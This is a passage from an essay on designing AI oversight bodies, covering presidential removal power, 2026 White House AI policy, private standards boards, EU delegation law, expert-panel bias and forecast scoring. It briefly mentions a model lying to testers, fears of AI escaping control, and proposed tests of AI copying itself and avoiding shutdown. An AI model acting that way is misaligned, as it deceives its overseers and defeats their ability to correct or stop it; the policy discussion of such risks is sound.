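If the law protects board members from dismissal, a new president fills one seat at the end of his first year, a second a year later and a third at the end of his third year. He therefore has a majority for little more than one year of his term, or for about five years out of eight if he wins a second term. If the law does not protect the members, he can dismiss all five on his first day and appoint a new board as fast as the Senate confirms it.

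How long a new President waits for a majority depends on the panel size and term length that legislators choose. With three members and three-year terms, he would have a majority after two years. With seven members and seven-year terms, he would fill his fourth seat three weeks before leaving office. The Federal Reserve's seven governors have 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a President could wait about seven years, although governors often resign early.

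If a new President had to wait three years to control a panel's votes, voters who elected him to tighten or loosen the rules would see several generations of AI models released under the old policy. This is a practical example of the problem Roberts objects to. Legislators could shorten the wait, or let a new President name the chair immediately, as he can at the FTC, so that he controls the agenda before he controls the votes.

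The FTC also shows that a President may want more than a majority. When Trump took office, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The former chair resigned, as is customary, which left two of each, and Trump's nominee for the empty seat was already before the Senate. He would soon have had a three-to-two majority without dismissing anyone. Dismissing both Democrats removed the commissioners most likely to publish a dissent. The law still bars any party from holding more than three of the five seats, but it does not require a President to fill the other two. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two members.

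The Congressional Research Service suggests some procedural rules that Congress may still impose. Congress could require a minimum number of members for a board to act. This would discourage mass dismissals, since they could leave the board unable to act, but it would also let the Senate block the board by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress could also require more than a simple majority for decisions, so that the President's appointees need a vote from the other party.

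The effect of either rule on an AI board would depend on what happens when the board can't act. If developers need its approval to release a model, an empty board stops every release, so a President who wants new models released has to fill the seats. If the board has to act to stop a release, as the Commerce Department would under Anthropic's draft bill, an empty board lets every model through. A President who disliked regulation could then disable the board by dismissing a few members. Anthropic's bill would require a judge's consent to a halt, which would protect developers from a vindictive government, but a judge couldn't stop a release unless the department asked.

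### How the White House oversaw AI in 2026

American AI oversight already depends almost entirely on the President's staff. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), so the White House has worked through executive orders, existing powers and requests to companies.

In May 2026 the administration was considering reviewing new models before release. Hatheway cites a New York Times report that one option would put the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge, although they would not necessarily be able to block a model. In June the President signed an executive order creating a testing programme, which the government described as voluntary and planned to keep classified.

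Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* gives the harshest account of what followed. It was written by Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who contributed to the administration's AI strategy. He argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system, because the government had forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. He also wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval, and he predicted that every request for a general release would be refused until a standard existed. Ball begins with a disclaimer that he is not giving OpenAI's view, and his apparent connection to a company whose model was affected is relevant to weighing his account.

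Other reports confirm that the government restricted both models, but they complicate his explanation. The administration acted against Fable 5 under export-control powers, not the June order, and OpenAI agreed to the restrictions on its model. His prediction was too pessimistic, because Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July after the federal government approved it.

His complaint about missing standards is more convincing. Anthropic said at the time that the government had shown the company almost none of its evidence. When a company agrees to a request from officials, courts have no order to review and committees have no written decision to question. Majone made the same criticism of European agencies that ministers steered informally.

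Ball's account of CAISI, the government's AI testing office, is more serious and harder to confirm. He wrote that officials hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then dismissed him within days. He added that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm in the spring, and could not even communicate with other agencies. Hatheway partly supports this account, citing industry sources who told the Times that CAISI had been "sidelined". But she also reports that in early May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. If Ball is right, the office continued to make agreements in public while its staff could do little work.

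On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which uses his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that five days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The President can dismiss all of them at will, including, since the Slaughter ruling, the FTC chairman.

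According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, the force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It will review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements that don't require new laws. It is not a regulator and cannot approve or block a model.

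The force is accountable in the way Roberts had in mind. In his announcement, reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump says the force will report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and his chief of staff, so voters will know whom to blame. But they may not learn what the force found, since nothing in these reports suggests that it must publish its assessment, and its head runs agencies that work in secret.

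The force's two aims also conflict. Trump told it to ensure that America keeps its lead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The force may assess AI risks honestly even though its first task is to keep ahead of China, but sceptical readers have no assessment by an independent federal body to compare with its own.

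### Designs that limit dismissal

The Slaughter ruling applies to officials who exercise executive power, which includes writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing on the government's behalf. The Court said that Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. Congress could therefore set up an AI panel within the legislative branch, modelled on its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The President cannot dismiss the head of that office on his own. The panel could test models, question developers and publish its findings, but it couldn't block a release. A new majority in Congress could still close it by cutting its funding, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment.

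In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a five-member commission that could make rules for companies, impose penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He would prefer it to be independent but doubts that Congress can make it so. Instead, the President might publicly promise to remove members only for cause. The promise would be unenforceable, as Sunstein says, and a later President could decline to repeat it.

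A promise of this kind still has some value, because opponents can easily criticise a government that breaks it. After Nutt's dismissal, the British government published principles for scientific advice that committed ministers to respecting advisers' academic freedom, and it later referred to these principles in its code of conduct for ministers. But a President who dismissed commissioners despite a statute would hardly feel bound by his own promise. Three days after Sunstein's article appeared, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

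Congress could ask for less than Sunstein does and require the President to tell it in advance why he is dismissing a panel member. A similar rule, with 30 days' notice, covers inspectors general, who audit federal departments. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. The rule did not save their jobs, but because of it a court put on record that the dismissals were unlawful. It is uncertain whether even a notice rule would survive the reasoning in the Slaughter case.

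### A private standards board

Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for keeping the standards out of government. He points out that a FINRA-style body reporting to a Treasury official, or an office with the power to block models, would ultimately answer to someone the President can dismiss. His claim that every agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House goes further than the Supreme Court did, but it is true of any agency that could keep a model off the market.

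His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international standards, and it kept control of the committee for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 a board of full-time members replaced it. They gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over appointments, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards, and the United States uses a similar domestic board. An AI board would write the standard, and auditors like those California will license would check whether developers meet it.

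The design removes the President's power to dismiss the experts and spreads the remaining influence among several governments, but it does not remove political pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee demanded that the American accounting board relax its rules on valuing assets whose prices had collapsed, and threatened to act if it did not. The board eased the rules three weeks later. Its members kept their seats, but they knew that Congress could take away the board's role.

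The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private board. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Courts have since allowed private bodies to help regulate only if a public agency can review and overrule them. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An appeals court struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules, and Congress gave the agency that power within weeks.

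The same principle lay behind a 2024 appeals court ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Alpine Securities had argued that a private body could not put it out of business on its own authority. The court did not stop FINRA's proceedings altogether, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

Under these rulings, a private AI board can advise, or write standards that developers choose to follow, with little supervision. But it can bar a model from the market only if a public agency can overrule it, and the President can now fire that agency's heads at will. The private board still has one advantage over a government panel, because a President who wanted to help a developer would need the agency to reverse the board's finding openly.

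### States, Europe and international bodies

State regulators do not serve under the President, so the Slaughter ruling does not apply to them. California's attorney general, who enforces the state's frontier AI law, is elected separately, so the governor cannot dismiss him. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, regardless of federal policy on AI regulation.

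Congress can override state law, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals would have it do so in part. The White House issued an executive order against state AI rules in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but federal lawyers can challenge them in court, and federal officials can make grants depend on a state's cooperation. States also lack access to the classified intelligence that might show how foreign governments are using a model.

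The European Union takes a different approach, limiting the discretion of its specialist agencies so that they don't take over political decisions. In the Meroni case of 1958, an Italian steel company challenged a levy calculated by private-law bodies to which the European executive had delegated part of its work. The Court of Justice held that the executive could delegate clearly defined tasks under its own supervision but not wide discretion to make policy, because that would shift responsibility to people the treaty had not made responsible. The court relaxed the rule somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain trades. It allowed this because the law set precise conditions and courts could review each ban.

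The Meroni rule helps explain why EASA can certify aircraft while the European Commission adopts the binding safety rules. An EU agency for AI could probably test models against detailed criteria and refuse those that failed, but it could not decide how much risk Europeans should accept. That choice would remain with the Commission, the European Parliament and national governments.

This comes close to Roberts's goal of keeping discretion with someone who answers to voters, though the Commission answers to them less directly than a President does. The Commission is also harder for a single government to control, because the member states and the Parliament choose the commissioners for five years. The Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. The EU's AI experts are more exposed to influence, because the Commission selects them and decides whether to reappoint them.

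An international body would be even further from any one President's control, but a powerful member country can use the same methods against it. The World Trade Organization's appeals body needs three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 only one member remained. The body has been unable to hear new appeals since.

In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the international organisation that inspects chemical weapons, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the US government objected to his efforts to bring Iraq under inspection before the 2003 war. The member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then he had been replaced. Altman's proposed forum would certify companies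 and countries, so its founders would need to decide in advance how its director could be removed and how much of its budget any one government could withhold.

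## Influence by a school of thought

A panel that takes no money from AI companies and no orders from ministers can still be one-sided if its members think alike. AI experts have often trained in the same few laboratories, applied to the same foundations for grants and learned from one another's papers. If a model lies to its testers in an artificial experiment, a member from one background may see an early warning, while a member from another may blame the experiment's design. If everyone on the panel comes from the first background, probably nobody will question the design.

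Interest declarations do not reveal this kind of influence. Candidates for the European Commission's Scientific Panel do not have to state on the declaration form how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and they probably shouldn't have to. A belief is not a conflict of interest, and a minister could use the answers to pick a panel that agreed with her.

Shared assumptions remove much of the benefit of a panel. If 15 experts each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 95 per cent of the time. If shared assumptions make them all right or all wrong together, the panel does no better than one expert.

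Discussion can also push like-minded people further in the same direction. In 2005 Cass Sunstein and two colleagues gathered about 60 people in Colorado into small groups of either liberals or conservatives to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex partnerships. Most groups ended with more extreme views and less internal disagreement. These were ordinary citizens talking briefly about politics, so specialists with data may behave differently.

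### Three camps on AI risk

People who argue about AI policy fall roughly into three camps. The first fears catastrophe, either because AI systems escape human control or because they help a few people to kill many. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This camp wants models tested before release and a power to stop dangerous ones. It argues that governments should not wait for proof of the danger, because that proof might come only with a disaster.

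Another camp focuses on harms that AI already causes. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man in 2020 after a faulty facial recognition match, and the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Its members want checks for discrimination, protection for workers and a way for victims to get compensation. They point out that the victims of a rogue AI, by contrast, are hypothetical.

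The remaining camp thinks delay is the greater danger. Its members expect AI to bring new medicines and economic growth, and many fear that China will take the lead if America hesitates. They generally prefer to punish misuse under existing law and regard forecasts of catastrophe as untestable speculation.

Each camp accuses the others of having too much influence. Critics of the camp that warns of catastrophe say a few rich donors fund it. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had funded fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian in 2024 that industry lobbying had pushed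 the risk of extinction off the political agenda, much as tobacco companies had delayed action on smoking. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly.

All of these complaints have some basis, because every camp has wealthy backers. Moskovitz's foundation funds the camp worried about catastrophe, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations fund work on present harms. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side.

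Funding also crosses between camps. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed. Declaring a foundation's grant won't reveal such links unless someone also looks up what the foundation's donors own.

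Many researchers do not fit neatly into any camp. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### The American vaccine committee

The US government has acted on the claim that a school of thought controlled an expert panel. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines, and most private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends.

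Kennedy gave his reasons in a Wall Street Journal article that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) republished. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and of approving any vaccine put before it. But he added that the members were not necessarily corrupt, and that most probably meant to serve the public. The problem, he wrote, was their "immersion in a system of industry-aligned incentives and paradigms". This comes close to saying that a school of thought had captured them. In its announcement, HHS (2025) also gave the reason that the previous administration had appointed 13 of the members in 2024, so the new one could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

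He cited a real but old failure. A congressional investigation found that four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for a rotavirus vaccine in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines. He also wrongly claimed that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine. It withdrew its support for that same rotavirus vaccine in 1999, and in 2016 it advised against using the nasal flu vaccine in the coming season.

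Kennedy announced the first new members two days after the dismissals. Appointments had usually taken about two years and involved a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation and review by a steering committee, according to Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the court ruling that later suspended most of the new appointments.

The new committee soon changed the government's advice. In June it voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it stopped recommending COVID vaccines as routine and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether to give the hepatitis B vaccine when the mother had tested negative for the virus. In January 2026 HHS cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting even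 the new committee.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued, and on 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions it performs. Murphy found that only six of the 15 current members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and he had assumed that two of the six were qualified because they joined after the groups filed their motion. He objected that a committee of non-experts could not represent the range of views among experts, and he did not decide whether the members shared Kennedy's opinions.

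Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments and the January changes. He also suspended every vote the committee had taken after 11 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*. His order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members, so the committee could no longer meet.

The ruling has weaknesses. Murphy suspended 13 members but had found fault with the expertise of only nine. According to *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the government had argued that a suspension should remove only as many members as necessary to cure the imbalance. Murphy also had little evidence about the members, because the government relied on the short biographies on the committee's website. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri, a lawyer who supports the replacement, blames the Justice Department for not filing the members'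 full records. He thinks the replacement moved the committee towards balance because some new members worried about safety while others promoted vaccines as their predecessors had.

The government appealed only against the suspension of the members, so the votes and the January changes remained blocked. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief appeals judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained why he was entitled to block the appointments (Cyprus Mail, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). The government's lawyer said that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because the courts might block any new members too. The academy's lawyer had indeed promised to challenge any committee that lacked qualified members or a proper selection process (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*,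 2026). Siri replies that Kennedy could appoint a new committee at any time.

By early December 2026, Kennedy had seated no replacements, although the CDC had asked for nominations. A new flu vaccine that regulators approved in August has no committee recommendation, so private insurers need not cover it, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

### Correcting a biased panel, or creating one

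Defenders of the old committee cannot settle the argument by saying that its members were experts, because a whole profession can share a mistake. A minister who believes that one school of thought has too much influence over an AI panel may be right, but she will also be tempted to replace the panel with people from her own school.

Evidence of specific errors is the best sign that a correction is honest. If an AI panel had rejected five models as too dangerous, and other countries had released all five without harm, a minister could ask which assumption misled the panel. Kennedy's main example was a vaccine that the committee had later stopped recommending, which suggests the committee could correct its own mistakes.

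Outsiders can also check a minister's claim to be restoring balance if she publishes her criteria for new members, invites applications and appoints some people who disagree with her. Kennedy's appointees disagreed with one another, as the 8–3 vote shows, but he chose the first of them too quickly for outsiders to check much. He also bypassed the committee both before and after he replaced it, which suggests that he wanted something besides better advice.

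Adding members is a gentler remedy than dismissing them. With eight new sceptics on a panel of 17, the original members keep a majority, but the newcomers can question witnesses and publish their disagreement. Kennedy could fairly object that this leaves bad advice in force for years. If that advice is causing deaths, the delay will cause more. Ministers persuaded by this argument should ask whether they would accept a successor with opposing views dismissing the whole panel.

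### The balance of the EU's Scientific Panel

The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider nationality and gender when it chooses the panel's 60 members, but not their opinions about AI.

At least ten of the 60 members work or have worked for organisations that focus mainly on severe risks from advanced AI or on other catastrophes. They include Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members chose as chair, used to run a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. Other members come from fields closer to the present-harms camp. Judith Simon is a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology, Michèle Finck is a law professor, and Walter Quattrociocchi studies misinformation. Many of the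 rest are computer scientists with no obvious allegiance. None of the members is a prominent advocate of faster development.

Someone's employer is a poor guide to their beliefs, so this count shows a tendency at most. The tendency has an innocent explanation. The Commission asked for experts in testing models, cyberattacks and biological misuse, and people who fear catastrophe have done much of the work in those fields. Murphy judged the vaccine committee's balance against its function, and by that standard specialists in severe risks belong on a panel that warns about dangerous models. But the AI Act's definition of systemic risk also covers serious harm to fundamental rights and society, so specialists in those harms belong there as well.

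The rule against company ties protects the panel from one kind of influence, but it probably also narrows the range of opinion, because many people who favour faster development work for AI companies. The companies' seats on the Advisory Forum do not make up for this, because the forum cannot issue alerts.

Ten like-minded members cannot control the panel, since an alert needs 31 votes. They could have more influence over which problems it investigates, especially if the chair shares their outlook. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing the topics that members proposed but the panel declined to pursue.

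### Recording disagreement

Opposing views on a panel are of little use to a minister if the panel's report does not show them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, is meant to avoid this. More than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report reviews the evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

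The report describes disagreements within each subject. Some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages. Experts differ greatly on how likely people are to lose control of AI. For the years to 2030, the report treats a slowdown, steady progress and sharp acceleration as all plausible. A minister who reads it will know that nobody can honestly promise her one outcome.

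Under this method, readers learn that "some experts" hold a view, but not how many or who they are, so a position with two supporters can look much like one with fifty. The choice of which risks to cover is also a matter of judgment. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities. Someone in the present-harms camp could agree with every statement in the 2026 edition and still object to its selection of risks.

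The UN's panel has drawn stronger criticism. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel smoothed its members' views into a consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point", although its task includes documenting disagreement. The panel could learn from the American reactor safety committee, whose members add comments under their own names.

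Even one dissenter can change how a group behaves. The political scientist Frank Cross and the legal scholar Emerson Tiller studied panels of three American appeals judges in cases where legal doctrine pointed against the majority's political preferences. Panels with a judge appointed by the other party followed the doctrine nearly twice as often as panels without one, perhaps because that judge could expose the others if they ignored it. But an AI panel, unlike a court, often won't have a settled doctrine to point to. Ministers could also use a minority report as an excuse to ignore a 14–1 vote, so the panel should always publish the vote count.

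### Requiring balance by law

American law has required balanced committees since 1972, but the requirement has rarely been enforced. In 1989 a consumer group challenged a food safety committee that had no consumer advocate. The challenge failed on appeal. Each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion, and one argued that courts could not apply the rule at all. The appeals court that covers Boston has since held that judges can review a committee's balance, which is why Murphy could act.

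The government can also weaken the rule without repealing it. In December 2025 the Trump administration stopped requiring agencies to write a plan showing how each committee would achieve balance. According to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, the CDC renewed the vaccine committee's charter for two years in April 2026, with wider membership criteria that now name specialties such as toxicology and biostatistics. The site belongs to Children's Health Defense, a campaign group that Kennedy used to chair. Those specialties are relevant to vaccine safety, but the change also lets the official who chooses the members define what balance means.

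Murphy did enforce the law, and the country has had no working vaccine committee for more than eight months. An AI law could give judges a milder remedy, such as ordering the minister to fill the next vacancies from a neglected field while the panel keeps working. The AI law should define balance by discipline and experience, which a judge can check, rather than reserve seats for the three camps. Reserved seats would make members delegates of their camps, and the camps that matter may change between 2026 and 2030.

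### Joint studies and forecasting scores

Researchers who disagree sometimes make progress by designing a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reported that everyday happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth had found no such limit. They reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and concluded in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth of people.

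Disagreements about AI catastrophe are harder to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who feared an AI catastrophe and 11 who doubted it. After long discussion, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, of a terrible outcome within the next thousand years, so they disagreed largely about how soon it might happen. They also identified evidence that would shift their views, such as tests by 2030 showing that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A panel could start by commissioning those tests.

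Another proposal is to give more weight to members whose past forecasts were accurate. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method of this kind, which analysts have used to study nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. The analysts ask each expert questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn, then weight the experts by their performance.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If two of three events occur, a member who gave each event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 3, or 0.24. A member who gave each event a 60 per cent chance scores (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36) ÷ 3, or about 0.23, which is slightly better because she was less confident about the event that did not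 happen. If all three had happened, the first member would have done much better, scoring 0.04 against 0.16. Three events are therefore far too few to rank the members.

An AI safety panel could collect enough forecasts to score its members on questions that can be checked, such as whether anyone will bypass a model's safeguards within 30 days of its release. Publishing the scores would show which members understand safeguards. It would show little about who is right on extinction, because nobody has tested whether skill at forecasting checkable questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

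Scoring forecasts of the catastrophe itself does not solve the problem. Suppose one member puts the risk at 10 per cent a year, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and five years pass without a catastrophe. The second member scores better every year, so a panel that weighted members by accuracy would steadily give that member more influence. But even if the first member's estimate was exactly right, there was a 59 per cent chance of five years without a catastrophe.
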